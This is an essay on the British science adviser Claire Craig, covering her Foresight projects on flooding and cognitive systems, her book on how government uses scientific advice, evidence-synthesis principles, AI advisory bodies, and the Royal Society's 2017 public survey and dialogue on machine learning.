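# Claire Craig on science advice, public views of AI and AI policy

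## Craig's career and the Foresight programme

Claire Craig is a British geophysicist and former civil servant. She ran Foresight, the UK government's programme of science-based studies of the long-term future, and later directed policy at the Royal Society while it produced its 2017 reports on machine learning and data governance. Her views on AI policy are of interest because she has spent about twenty years working on what kinds of evidence a government should hear before it decides about a new technology.

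Science advice is the supply of research knowledge and expert judgement to people who make public decisions. Its official centre in Britain is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet directly and, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Claire Craig*, also works to improve the way departments create and use evidence. The Government Office for Science supports the adviser, as the Office of Science and Technology, then part of the Department of Trade and Industry, did in the early 2000s. The Royal Society, the national academy of science, is a self-governing fellowship outside this structure. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes it as offering "independent, expert and timely advice" to decision makers in Britain and abroad. Craig has worked both within the government structure and at the Royal Society.

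### Career

Craig completed a doctorate in geophysics at Cambridge in 1985, with a thesis on numerical models of convection in the Earth's mantle, then did research at the University of Texas at Austin. She then held several jobs outside research. The University of Bath's oration for her honorary degree lists the Home Office, the consultancy McKinsey, where she advised energy and finance companies on strategy, and a new science centre in Bristol. She also ran the environment group of the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' organisation.

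She then joined the Civil Service to run Foresight, and in 2006 received a CBE for leading it. She moved to the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, where she worked on capability reviews of the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office, and she also directed strategy at the Department of Trade and Industry and the Office of Fair Trading. She returned to science advice to lead the Government Office for Science, under Sir John Beddington, according to her University of Cambridge biography, and then under Sir Mark Walport. Her exact rank there is unclear, because the Royal Society's *Dr Claire Craig CBE* lists her as "Former Deputy Head" and other biographies list her as "Director".

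In 2016 she became the Royal Society's Chief Science Policy Officer. Besides the 2017 reports, the Society's AI work in those years included a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre on AI narratives, the stories people tell about intelligent machines. From 2019 to 2025 she was Provost, or head, of The Queen's College, Oxford, and during that time she sat on the government's AI Council. She had already written a short book about her time in government, and as Provost she published a second book, *Storylistening*, with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon.

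She is now Vice-President for evidence at the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which links people who advise governments. According to INGSA's *Dr Claire Craig*, she is leading the creation of its European chapter, whose pilot project looked at how language, culture and context affect how people give and receive advice. She holds a fellowship at Durham University from October to December 2026. According to Durham University's *Dr Claire Craig, CBE*, her plans there include using storylistening to explore fairness between generations.

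### What Craig inherited

Her biographies differ on whether she established Foresight or joined to run it, but government records show that she joined. The government decided on the programme in a White Paper of May 1993, according to a UK Parliament note, and the science minister set up its steering group that year (Hansard, 1997). The first round began in 1994 and the second in 1999, the minister Alan Johnson told the Commons (Hansard, 2001). Julie Carney was the director in July 2000, when the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) held a debate on Foresight. Craig appears as director in the flood report of April 2004, so she took over between those dates. On her page at The Queen's College, Oxford, she writes more modestly that she received the CBE "for my part in developing" the programme.

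Foresight was very different in the 1990s. It began with 15 expert panels on subjects such as materials and financial services, and its second round involved 500 to 600 people, most of them part-time volunteers. Some speakers at the 2000 debate thought the panel reports lacked depth and rigour, and one saw the panels as a way to buy the government time. Others replied that the panels were meant to provoke thought and introduce people to each other, not to produce plans.

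The government reviewed the Foresight programme in 2001 and relaunched it in 2002 as a series of separate projects. Sir David King, then Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2003) that 25 staff and a range of outside experts were working on it. By 2020 the programme had published 28 major projects, according to Foresight (2020).

### How a project works

Each project starts from a question. In answers printed in Hansard's *Foresight Round*, Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, said the Chief Scientific Adviser would bring together leading innovators to produce about a dozen ideas, consult business, universities and government on them, and then agree a programme. King chose the two pilots, flooding and cognitive systems, himself after consultation, and ministers endorsed his choice.

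A small group of experts next works out which questions the project has to answer and which forces drive the outcome. They commission reviews in which specialists summarise their field's knowledge of one part of the problem. The team then picks a few large uncertainties that nobody can resolve, such as how society will govern itself in sixty years, and uses them to build a handful of contrasting scenarios. Where the subject allows it, modellers calculate what would happen in each.

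The people who would have to act on the findings are involved throughout the project. In the flood project, the environment minister, Elliot Morley, chaired a stakeholder group that included the Treasury, the Environment Agency and the Association of British Insurers. The findings are independent of government and do not count as policy, but by publication the sponsoring minister's department has been familiar with them for months. An action plan follows, with a review after one year and usually a second review three to five years after the project ends.

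### Future flooding

The flood project ran for about eighteen months, cost around £1 million and involved some 60 experts. Their report, Foresight's *Future Flooding*, looked at the years 2030 to 2100 because engineering works on this scale last a long time. Planning was already starting for the replacement or upgrade of the Thames Barrier around 2030, and some of the Victorian sewers under British cities will be 250 years old by the end of the century.

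The team defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences, which gives an average annual damage. For example, a flood that would cost £500 million and has a one in a hundred chance of happening in any year adds £5 million to the average. The team built four scenarios from two axes, one for social values and one for where power lies, and assigned a level of greenhouse gas emissions to each scenario.

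| Scenario | Values | Power lies | Emissions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | Consumerist | Increasingly with international institutions | High | 3.5% |
| National Enterprise | Consumerist | At national and local level | Medium-high | 2% |
| Local Stewardship | Community | At national and local level | Medium-low | 1.25% |
| Global Sustainability | Community | Increasingly with international institutions | Low | 2.75% |

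The modellers first assumed that flood policy and spending would stay as they were. At the time, flooding did about £1.4 billion of damage in an average year. By the 2080s, annual damage rose in all four futures, by less than £1 billion under Local Stewardship and by around £27 billion under World Markets. The number of people at high risk of flooding from rivers and the sea rose from 1.6 million to between 2.3 and 3.6 million.

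The ranking changes if one measures damage as a share of national income. World Markets is rich enough to absorb much of its loss, and in the two community-minded futures the share is lower than at present. National Enterprise does worst, because it combines considerable climate change with weak growth.

Each of the four scenarios changes society and emissions together, so the team could not tell from them how much of the £27 billion was due to the climate. They therefore ran World Markets a second time with low emissions. Annual damage from rivers and the sea fell from about £21 billion to about £15 billion, but most of the increase remained. Much of it must come from what people build, where they build it and what it is worth.

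In the second half of the project, the team tested around 120 responses, from flood warnings to sea walls. No single response was enough, and none scored highly on both effectiveness and sustainability in all four scenarios. Several did well in three, including storing water across whole river catchments, land-use planning and moving coastal defences inland. A combined portfolio reduced worst-case river and coastal flood damage from £20 billion a year to about £2 billion, which was still double the damage at the time. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. Under the Global Sustainability scenario, the team estimated that engineering would cost £52 billion if used alone, against £22 billion if combined with other measures.

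In March 2005 the government published *Making Space for Water*, a strategy for England that adopted the report's portfolio approach. The planning rules for building in flood-prone areas also drew on the report. The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) quotes the Treasury, which cited *Future Flooding* when announcing that spending on flood and erosion risk would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. The Flood and Water Management Act of 2010 was partly a response to issues the project had identified, according to RGS-IBG's *Reducing the human misery and financial cost of future floods*.

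It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Two of the four people who wrote the 2011 review had been among the project's lead experts, so its praise should be treated with some caution. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) give a more detached account in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, though Foresight commissioned that one too. Serious floods in 2000 had already alarmed ministers, and the environment department and its agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001. The project borrowed heavily from their work. One official put Foresight's weight in the new strategy at "30 to 40 per cent". Another thought the government would have reached the same point eventually, but less thoroughly. That seems about right, since the project brought existing knowledge together at a good moment and quantified it in a way the Treasury could use.

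### Cognitive systems

The other pilot, on AI, ran from April 2002 to November 2003. Its purpose was to find out whether brain scientists and computer scientists, who had worked apart for a decade or more, had reason to work together again. It is doubtful how much of the project was Craig's. Foresight's *Where brains meet technology* names Sir John Taylor, head of the research councils, as project director and does not list Craig in the team, and she may have joined Foresight after the project began.

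Unlike the flooding project, this one did not use a set of contrasting futures. Specialists wrote 11 reviews, from which participants drew four "grand challenges" for joint research. A conference backed three of them. The project cost £355,000 against a budget of £250,000. Foresight (2004) reported a year later that four research councils and the Wellcome Trust had invited joint proposals and received 15 by the end of 2004. Nobody had planned or budgeted for that follow-up, so an action plan became a fixed part of later projects.

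Some of its forecasts about AI have held up better than others. The overview held that more computing power alone would not take machines from recognising speech to natural dialogue. Machines now hold such dialogues, and vast computing power is a large part of the reason, though new methods also mattered. The participants predicted the politics better. They expected artificial cognitive systems to raise hard questions in driving, education and military work, and wanted public debate about these questions before the products arrived.

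### What scenarios can and cannot show

A scenario is a conditional estimate of the damage that would follow if society and the climate developed in a particular way and policy stayed the same. The flood team attached no probabilities to its four futures, so the range between the lowest and highest figures is not a margin of error, and there is no reason to think the middle of the range more likely than the ends. Later events also cannot easily refute such a study, because the real future will be a mixture of the four. The same caution applies to the official flood assessment twenty years later, the Environment Agency's *Transforming our understanding of flood and coastal erosion risk in England* (2024). The agency describes its future estimates as showing the potential for risk to increase "rather than a prediction", and it produces them by combining today's infrastructure with the projected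 future climate.

Scenarios can test a plan. A measure that works in three very different futures is safer than one that works extremely well in only one, and a planner can identify it without knowing which future is coming. Scenarios can also show which assumptions matter most, provided the team varies them one at a time. Two respondents to the 2011 survey complained that the flood project had mostly failed to do this.

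Dunleavy and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the method worked across the programme. They reviewed eight projects using surveys, systematic web searches and fifty interviews. The flooding and obesity projects had major effects in most sectors, Cognitive Systems had moderate effects, and a project on the electromagnetic spectrum had few traceable ones. The successful projects began with tightly defined questions and gave their reviewers specific things to answer, while the weaker ones commissioned many general reviews and could not synthesise them. Some interviewees thought Foresight relied too heavily on scenarios, and one consultant remarked that "reading other people's scenarios is notoriously boring". One researcher said that the Department for Transport had built a project's scenarios into its business planning, but the evaluators could find nobody at the department to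 confirm it.

All of this measures influence. The evaluators did not test how well the scenarios described the future. The closest thing to a check was an update of the analysis after the 2007 floods, which reached much the same conclusions, but members of the original team worked on it.

The evaluators also reported "quite scathing criticism" that some projects had left out social science and economics, or had started with them and then moved back towards the natural sciences. They were surprised that philosophy played so little part, and recommended that every project include social science from the start and, where relevant, the humanities. Foresight in Craig's time made only limited use of evidence from the humanities, public participation and lived experience, although Durham's biography dates her interest in such evidence to early in her career.

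## Expert advice: "How Does Government Listen to Scientists?"

After leaving government, Craig wrote *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?* (Craig, 2019), a 70-page book about science advice. It came out in the summer of 2018, though it is dated 2019. It covers several subjects that Foresight had mostly neglected, including public engagement and the effect of stories on decisions. Craig aims to spread practical knowledge that some advisers and officials have had for years and others still lack, and to connect it with research on modelling, futures, narrative and behaviour.

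### One person has to decide

Craig starts from the position that every academic discipline may be relevant to any significant policy question. All knowledge is also uncertain, so a discussion of what a government ought to know could go on forever. She limits the discussion by focusing on the moment when one person, typically a minister or a mayor, makes a decision and will have to account for it in public.

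A minister wants to know what will happen if they act, but observations can only be about the past. Craig compares the minister, who feels the pain of a decision before seeing its results, to the White Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who lives backwards and cries out before she pricks her finger.

This picture leaves out a good deal, because cabinets, parliaments and officials make many decisions together over months or years. Craig allows for that in an article for her publisher with the same title as the book, where she claims only that government "sometimes importantly" comes down to such moments. The picture does explain why she cares so much about timing and plain speech, since a correct answer is useless to a minister who gets it too late or cannot follow it. It also explains why she tells scientists that science alone will not determine the answer to a policy question. The minister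 also has to consider cost, law, fairness and what voters will accept.

### The Fukushima emergency

The first chapter is about the conditions in which science can help. Its detailed examples are the Fukushima emergency of 2011 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, according to a notice of the book in the Arabic journal *Hikama*, *كيف تستمع الحكومة للعلماء؟* ("How Does Government Listen to Scientists?", 2021).

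On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck about 70 miles off Sendai. It was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, de Saille and Matanle write. The reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down, but the tsunami that followed cut the power needed to cool their fuel. Ministers in London had to decide within days what to tell British nationals in Japan, many of whom lived in Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres from the plant.

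The ministers met in COBR, the government's emergency committee. Their scientific advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership changes with each emergency. According to the Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' *Evidence synthesis for policy* (2018), this time it included the nuclear regulator, the Health Protection Agency and the Department of Health, as well as the National Nuclear Laboratory, industry and universities from outside government.

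SAGE worked out a "reasonable worst case", the most severe outcome its members thought plausible enough to plan for, rather than trying to predict what the reactors would do. *Fukushima*, a set of slides by Beddington (2011), then Chief Scientific Adviser, lists the worst case alongside modelling of the radioactive plume, travel advice, and the safety of food and water. SAGE concluded that even in the worst case, people outside the Japanese exclusion zone could manage the risk to their health with precautions, above all by staying indoors.

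The radiation risk therefore gave people no need to leave Tokyo. The Foreign Office still advised British nationals in Tokyo and further north to consider leaving, citing the situation at the plant and possible disruption to transport, power and supplies. SAGE had answered the question about radiation, but ministers also had to consider whether people would be able to buy food and travel.

The Ebola epidemic required a different mix of experts. Poverty, burial customs and distrust of officials helped the disease spread, so the government consulted anthropologists, behavioural scientists and historians as well as specialists in infectious disease. (The outbreak was in West Africa, not East Africa as the two academies state.) In both emergencies officials had to find the right experts within days, which they can do only if they already know them.

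Two emergencies that Craig's own colleagues handled cannot show how often this system works. The worst case at Fukushima did not happen, so there was no outcome to compare with SAGE's estimate of it.

### Risk and models

In the second chapter, Craig divides the work on risk between scientists, who identify risks and assess the options for managing them, and the government, which ultimately manages them. She also discusses how numbers, pictures and words affect a minister's understanding. A minister or a journalist can easily mistake a "reasonable worst case" for a forecast, for example.

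The third chapter is about the future. It covers Foresight as well as computer models, which use past data to work out what might follow from a choice. In a later article, *How policymakers should think about the future*, Craig says models are also valuable because building one requires the people who supply the data to talk to those who choose the assumptions and those whom the results will affect. She calls all models "in some sense fictions" because they leave out most of reality, and thinks stories can serve some of the same purposes.

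*Computational modelling for decision-making* (Calder, Craig and colleagues, 2018) goes into much more detail. Three of its 19 authors wrote the paper, and Craig only gave final comments. The paper condenses a longer government review, *Computational modelling*, for which she was one of the chapter authors.

The paper distinguishes five purposes a model can have. A predictive model has to anticipate outcomes nobody knows yet, and a good fit to existing data does not show that it can. An explanatory model traces how one thing might lead to another, and can do this well without predicting anything. Other models test the logic of a theory or design, illustrate an idea, or serve as a loose analogy. People make mistakes when they use a model for a purpose it was not built for. For example, a costing model for rail tickets would be a bad guide to the order in which to upgrade signals, because it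 does not include how signals depend on each other. Reading Foresight's £27 billion of flood damage as a forecast would be the same kind of mistake.

Calder and colleagues end with two checklists. The first is for people who commission or build a model, and has nine headings, from purpose to resources. They should ask, among other things, what the model can leave out, what other assumptions they could have made, and who will decide that the model is no longer useful. The second has ten questions for anyone thinking of using an existing model:

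- Does it answer my problem?
- Do I agree with its assumptions?
- Has anyone validated it sufficiently against real data?
- If its empirical basis is weak, is that good enough for my needs?
- Does the documentation let me understand how it works?
- Is the output clear?
- Is the output plausible beside other sources of information?
- Have the modellers recorded the uncertainty properly?
- Is this the use the model was designed for, or one compatible with it?
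- Did other users or affected people take part, and do they find it useful?

The paper classes machine learning, in which computers learn from examples, as "black-box" modelling, because it fits patterns in data without revealing how it works. It describes the method as most valuable where people have plenty of data and little prior understanding, but warns that the results might be hard to explain and reliable only in narrow contexts. The warning about narrow contexts is out of date, since a single language model now handles a very wide range of tasks. Results are still hard to explain, which makes several of the ten questions hard to answer for a modern AI system. For example, a user cannot easily agree or disagree with the assumptions of a system that its own developers only partly understand.

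### Arguments about science and arguments about values

The fourth chapter is about several publics, including the courts and the markets. Craig points out that ordinary language is the only language scientists of different disciplines share, so an expert who writes plainly for the public also helps other experts.

Craig claims that disputes about narrow points of science can act as "lightning rods". People argue about a measurement because arguing about what they want is less comfortable. Bovine tuberculosis, one of the policy areas she mentions, is a likely example. The disease infects badgers as well as cattle, and some policies involve culling badgers. Opponents and supporters argue about how much culling reduces the disease in cattle, but many also disagree about whether it is acceptable to kill wild animals to protect farmers' livelihoods, which no field trial can settle. The argument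 continued even though British governments had commissioned nine expert-led reviews of the problem by the end of 2018.

An official could misuse this claim to dismiss a real scientific disagreement as "really about values". Whether culling works is a factual question, and if it did nothing, there would be no case for it, whatever people thought about badgers. One rough test is to ask the people arguing whether they would change their minds if the finding went the other way. If none of them would, they probably disagree about something other than the science.

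Craig adds that information alone does not change people's minds. In *A scientist's guide to citizen engagement*, an extract from the book, she writes that in many circumstances more information drives groups further apart, because each side notices the evidence that suits it. Later research suggests this is too pessimistic. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave factual corrections to more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found no correction that made people hold a false belief more firmly. People can still accept a fact without changing their view of the policy, which fits Craig's point about lightning rods quite well.

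### Ministers, scientists and brokers

The final chapter, Craig's *How to Ensure That When a Minister Meets a Nobel Laureate*, is about that meeting. The minister is usually under pressure to act, while the scientist risks their reputation by getting involved in policy. Research may come too late for the decision or get ahead of policy. Craig also describes an important third person, the broker, who chooses which evidence and people the minister sees and may not be in the room. She did this work for much of her career.

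In her publisher's article, Craig retells a story from the marine scientist Jane Lubchenco, who worked in the Obama administration. Joe Biden, then Vice-President, told Lubchenco he was surprised that she was a scientist, because he had understood everything she said. Craig wants to make that surprise impossible, and she also wants scientists to stop being surprised when a minister turns out to be clever and well-intentioned.

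Palgrave Macmillan's description of *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?* (2019) places the book within the frameworks of Roger Pielke and Sheila Jasanoff. Pielke, an American political scientist, described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out the range of available policies for the decision-maker to choose from. Craig thinks most advisers try to be honest brokers, and sums this up in the saying that scientists advise and ministers decide. By Pielke's definitions, though, SAGE acted more like a science arbiter in its work on radiation, since it answered a factual question and did not lay out a choice of policies.

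Jasanoff's work is harder to reconcile with that saying. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators, and found that scientists and officials negotiate where science stops and policy begins. The "reasonable worst case" is an example. Physics can describe how a reactor might fail, but someone has to decide which failures are likely enough to plan for, and that is partly a judgement about how much danger a country will pay to avoid. Before 2011 people in Japan had judged the danger to Fukushima too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing for it, although destructive tsunamis had struck in 1896 and 1933. Craig's division of labour is a sensible rule for a meeting, but scientific and policy questions can't be cleanly separated.

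### Confidential advice

Craig's most controversial view is that she would rather give advice confidentially than give none. Fiona Fox, who founded the Science Media Centre in London, quotes her as saying this in *Beyond the Hype* (2022).

Critics object that secrecy damages trust. Other scientists cannot check advice they have not seen, and the public may suspect that an adviser who works in private is telling ministers what they want to hear. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the government did not publish SAGE's membership or minutes. In May 2020 Sir David King, a former Chief Scientific Adviser who had relaunched Foresight, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

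Craig replied in a piece she wrote as Provost of Queen's. She agrees that fully transparent processes would always be better, and that a scientist who gets too close to a government may lose the confidence of others. But sometimes a scientist is the only person available to advise, has little control over the conditions, and knows that the politician will go ahead regardless. The scientist then has to judge whether it is better or worse to let the politician go ahead without advice. She has seen people knowingly risk their reputations to advise in these conditions.

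This argument is convincing for one scientist in a single case, but it is weaker as a general rule, because a government that can always count on confidential advice has less reason to publish any. The adviser can avoid much of the conflict by agreeing on a publication date at the start, since few emergencies require secrecy for long.

### Principles for evidence synthesis

An adviser who has brought the evidence together before a crisis is less likely to face that choice. Evidence synthesis means combining the findings of all the relevant research on a question, instead of relying on one study or one expert. Researchers publish more than two million papers a year, and a minister's question rarely falls within a single discipline. In June 2018 the two academies published their principles for doing this well. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *How can evidence best inform policy?* notes that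 a comment in *Nature* by Christl Donnelly, Craig and seven others, *Four principles to make evidence synthesis more useful for policy*, came out at the same time. Craig's co-authors included Sir Mark Walport, Sir Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, who had all served as Chief Scientific Adviser.

The Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' *Principles for good evidence synthesis for policy* gives 13 criteria under four headings.

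| Principle | A good synthesis |
|---|---|
| Inclusive | Brings policymakers into the work and meets their needs; draws on varied kinds of evidence; has a team with mixed skills |
| Rigorous | Uses the most comprehensive feasible body of evidence; recognises and minimises bias; has independent review |
| Transparent | Describes its question, methods, sources and quality checks; communicates complexities and disagreements; admits assumptions, limits, uncertainties and gaps; declares interests and manages conflicts |
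| Accessible | Is in plain language; is ready in time; is free online |

Some of these criteria conflict. A full systematic review can take many months, and a minister may have a week. The academies accept that a quick synthesis carries more risk of bias, but argue that one that is 80% complete before the decision can be worth far more than a fuller one the day after, provided the authors make its limits clear. They say less about another conflict. They want policymakers to take part from framing the question to interpreting the findings, but a department with a favoured policy could use that involvement to steer the result. The main protections are independent review and published search terms, and the academies would waive full publication only in "the most confidential situations".

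They also explain why good syntheses are scarce. The British system for assessing universities mainly rewards original research, so an academic who spends a year summarising other people's work gets little credit for it.

### What a practitioner's account can establish

Craig's book rests largely on what she saw. Her observations are good evidence of how advice happens, because few researchers are present when it is given. They can also show that something is possible, such as assembling a useful panel of nuclear and health experts within days. But they are not enough to establish how often advice changes decisions or whether it improves them. Dunleavy and colleagues came closer to answering the first question in their evaluation of Foresight.

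Published responses to the book have been friendly and have not tested its claims. The *Hikama* notice summarises it chapter by chapter. In Five Books' *Books by Claire Craig*, the philosopher and policy adviser Mahlet Zimeta says it helped her stop thinking about politics as an idealistic academic. She concluded from it that problems reach government because markets and industry could not solve them, so policymakers look for the "least worst" outcome. Her account is evidence that the book works for its intended readers, but her conclusion is too sweeping, since governments also deal with many routine matters.

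Agreement from other practitioners is better support. Dame Angela McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, estimates in Rice University's *Why governments need science advice* that writing a report is about 10% of the work, and that the rest is taking it to the people who should use it. She also says that scientists learned during the pandemic not to describe ministers as "following" the science. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Surviving 'the politics factory'*, the advisers who stood beside politicians reciting that slogan knew it was untrue. *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Geoff Mulgan, a former head of strategy in Downing Street, writes that following the science rarely makes choices simpler. These people worked in or near the same institutions as Craig, so their agreement is not fully independent. Durham University scheduled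 a public lecture by Craig for 23 November 2026 and put the slogan in quotation marks in its title, *"Following the science": How to Give and Receive Scientific Advice in Challenging Times*.

### Advice on AI

The book discusses AI alongside other examples such as climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops. Craig's main point about AI is that new forms of data science would probably need assessment on a shorter timescale than climate change, with new kinds of expert and public deliberation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) built its system to assess evidence that develops over decades. Craig also warned against assuming that the public will always want a human to approve an AI system's decisions.

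Craig soon had a chance to give such advice herself, as one of the first members of the AI Council, a committee of outside experts from business, universities and public bodies that the government appointed in 2019. Its main product was the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data, public trust and the adoption of AI. The Council asked for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The *Roadmap* was a collective document and ministers had their own reasons to want a strategy, so it is not possible to say how much Craig influenced either.

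The Council closed in 2023. The government's main source of technical advice on advanced AI is now the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Unlike the Council, whose members were part-time outsiders advising on strategy, the Institute employs its own researchers to test AI models and study their risks, so it produces new evidence as well as advice.

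The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026. The report can be judged against the 2018 principles, but the judgement that follows is the author's, not Craig's or the academies'.

The report does best on accessibility, since it is free online, has a summary for policymakers and uses fairly plain language. Timing is harder. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up, and most of the evidence in the February edition is now at least a year old. By the academies' 80% rule, that is still much better than waiting for a complete review.

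It is also inclusive in one sense, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It is only partly transparent. It states where evidence is thin and where experts disagree, but it does not give the search terms, databases and rules for including studies that the academies ask for, so readers cannot tell which studies were considered but left out. This also weakens its rigour, especially as much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the systems and choose which of their own results to publish. Publishing a search method with each edition would fix part of this with little effort.

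The AI report meets the criterion on types of evidence less well than the others. The academies say that public opinion and qualitative evidence may be important when the aim is to inform a wider debate in society. The report draws mainly on technical and social-science research about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, and contains little about which uses of AI people would accept, or on what terms.

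## Surveys and public dialogue: the 2017 reports on machine learning and data

In 2016 the Royal Society tried to find out which uses of machine learning the British public would accept, and why. It published the results in April 2017 together with its own policy advice. A second report, on data, followed in June.

### Who wrote the machine learning report

Peter Donnelly, a statistician at Oxford, chaired the 14-person working group responsible for the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017). Most of the other members were computer scientists, statisticians or mathematicians, but the group also included a lawyer, a cognitive scientist and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind. By the time the report came out, three of the academics had taken posts at Amazon, Uber and DeepMind. Members declared their interests and an independent panel reviewed the text, but the group advised against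 general rules on machine learning, and some members worked for companies that such rules would have affected.

As director of policy, Craig ran the team that supported the working group, and she is listed first among the staff who contributed. The project began in November 2015 under her predecessor, with Jessica Montgomery as project lead. Craig explained the findings in public, including in a 2017 *Guardian* article with Montgomery, but the conclusions are those of the working group and the Society.

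### What the survey found

The Society hired Ipsos MORI, which interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over at home across Great Britain between 22 January and 8 February 2016. Only 9% had heard of the term "machine learning", according to Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), and 3% felt they knew a fair amount or more about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of eight examples of it, most often computers that recognise speech.

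When asked about machine learning in general, 29% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the opposite and 36% thought they were equal. People were much more positive about science as a whole in an earlier survey, in which 55% said its benefits outweighed its harms. Answers varied widely across the eight examples.

| Use of machine learning | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater | Don't know |
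|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| Recognising speech and answering questions | 54% | 27% | 13% | 6% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 23% | 30% | 6% |
| Robots that help in the home, e.g. caring for older people | 38% | 28% | 28% | 7% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% | 6% |
| Advertisements based on web browsing | 24% | 40% | 28% | 8% |
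| Armed forces robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% | 7% |
| Stock market investment | 18% | 31% | 41% | 11% |

A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points on each figure, and more on the gap between two figures. Ipsos MORI counted advertising among the uses whose risks people thought greater, but the difference between 28% and 24% is too small to be sure. The larger gaps are real, though the wording of the questions probably explains part of them. For example, the question about facial recognition mentioned catching criminals but not innocent people whom a camera might misidentify.

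The question about government was worse because respondents had to choose between private development with rules (37%), public funding for research (34%), private development without rules (12%) and laws to discourage the technology (8%). Anyone who wanted both funding and rules could choose only one, so the 37% probably understates support for regulation.

Men, graduates and better-off people were generally more positive. Military robots were an exception, because 56% of people in the highest social grades thought the risks were greater, compared with 37% in the lowest.

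### The public dialogue

Because a survey of this kind mostly records first impressions, the Society also held a public dialogue, a structured discussion in which members of the public learn about a subject with specialists and then give considered views. Recruiters approached people in the street to find a mix of ages, ethnic groups and social backgrounds. In March 2016 one group met in London and another in Birmingham, each for a Friday evening and all of Saturday. Shorter evening groups met in Oxford, for people comfortable with technology, and in Huddersfield, for people who relied heavily on public services. An online panel of 244 people followed.

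Participants met members of the working group, asked questions and worked through eight case studies:

- health, such as cancer screening
- social care, with robots that adapt to a person's home
- marketing
- driverless vehicles
- finance, such as spotting fraud
- predicting patterns of crime
- tailored online lessons
- computer-written poetry

Ipsos MORI identified four initial attitudes to the technology among participants. They could see how it might affect their own lives, for good or ill. They thought it was important, with risks and benefits for society. They doubted that it could work, because they thought people were too individual for a machine to understand. And they were suspicious of its purpose. Almost everyone had more than one of these attitudes.

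Participants showed little interest in how the algorithms worked. They wanted to know who was using the technology and why, who would benefit, whether a machine was necessary, whether it would replace valuable human contact, and how serious a wrong decision would be. They therefore reached different conclusions about similar methods: everyone supported algorithms that look for fraud, but many were wary of algorithms that warn customers about their spending. They saw no point in machine-written poetry, but liked the idea of more accurate diagnosis as long as doctors stayed involved.

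Participants often asked for human involvement, for different reasons. Some thought a person would notice mistakes. One Londoner said "you need someone to blame when it goes wrong". An Oxford group would have accepted an algorithm's decision on a mortgage if they were told which criteria they had failed, because they could not do anything about a refusal without knowing the reason.

The Society's main message became that people's views of machine learning depend on how it is used. The method partly produced this finding, because people who spend a day on eight separate cases will naturally judge them separately. Ipsos MORI acknowledged that this focus on cases was one reason participants found general regulation hard to discuss. The survey supports the finding, with favourable answers ranging from 18% to 61% across uses, but it also asked about uses one at a time.

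The choice of examples can also influence participants. In Rodriguez's *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, a press report from 2017, the researcher Julia Powles pointed out that organisers had illustrated machine learning in medicine with a striking success in breast cancer diagnosis. Participants then felt "confident that misdiagnosis would not occur" often enough to endanger society, although nobody had shown this for computer diagnosis in general. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics added that people overlook risks to whole systems when companies present a technology as personal. Her criticism is only partly fair to these participants, who raised mass unemployment even though the organisers had not made jobs a topic.

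A dialogue like this is good for finding out why people hold their views and for raising concerns that its organisers did not expect. It cannot show how common those views are, because the groups were small and not randomly selected. It also cannot show what the wider public thinks, because most people have not spent a weekend with researchers as the participants did.

### Craig's seven questions

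In a talk on 14 November 2017, Craig described a range of reactions, from people who were comfortable with new technology to people who felt that machine learning challenged what it means to be human, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The impact on society of machine learning* (2017). Young people usually understood the technology more intuitively, but their reactions covered the same range. Some participants wanted a human involved in every important decision, while others thought a tired, overworked GP might diagnose less well than a machine.

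In her slides for the talk, Craig (2017), in *Machine learning*, listed the questions people ask:

- Who benefits, and who carries the risks?
- Who pays, and is it fair?
- What are the other options?
- What values are at stake?
- Who is in control?
- What might the unanticipated consequences be?
- Who or what can I trust?

One could ask the questions in this list about a vaccine or a new crop, since none is specific to machine learning. Craig added that the answers depend on the context. She linked the list to *Innovation: managing risk, not avoiding it*, Sir Mark Walport's 2014 report as Chief Scientific Adviser, which appeared while she was working under him. Walport had argued that people should ask which gene is involved, in which organism and for what purpose, because it makes little sense to ask whether genetic modification as a whole is good or bad.

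Before the Society held its dialogue, Craig was therefore already familiar with the idea that a technology should be judged by its uses. The participants' criteria match much of her list, which gives the list some support, but the dialogue was not an independent discovery of the principle.

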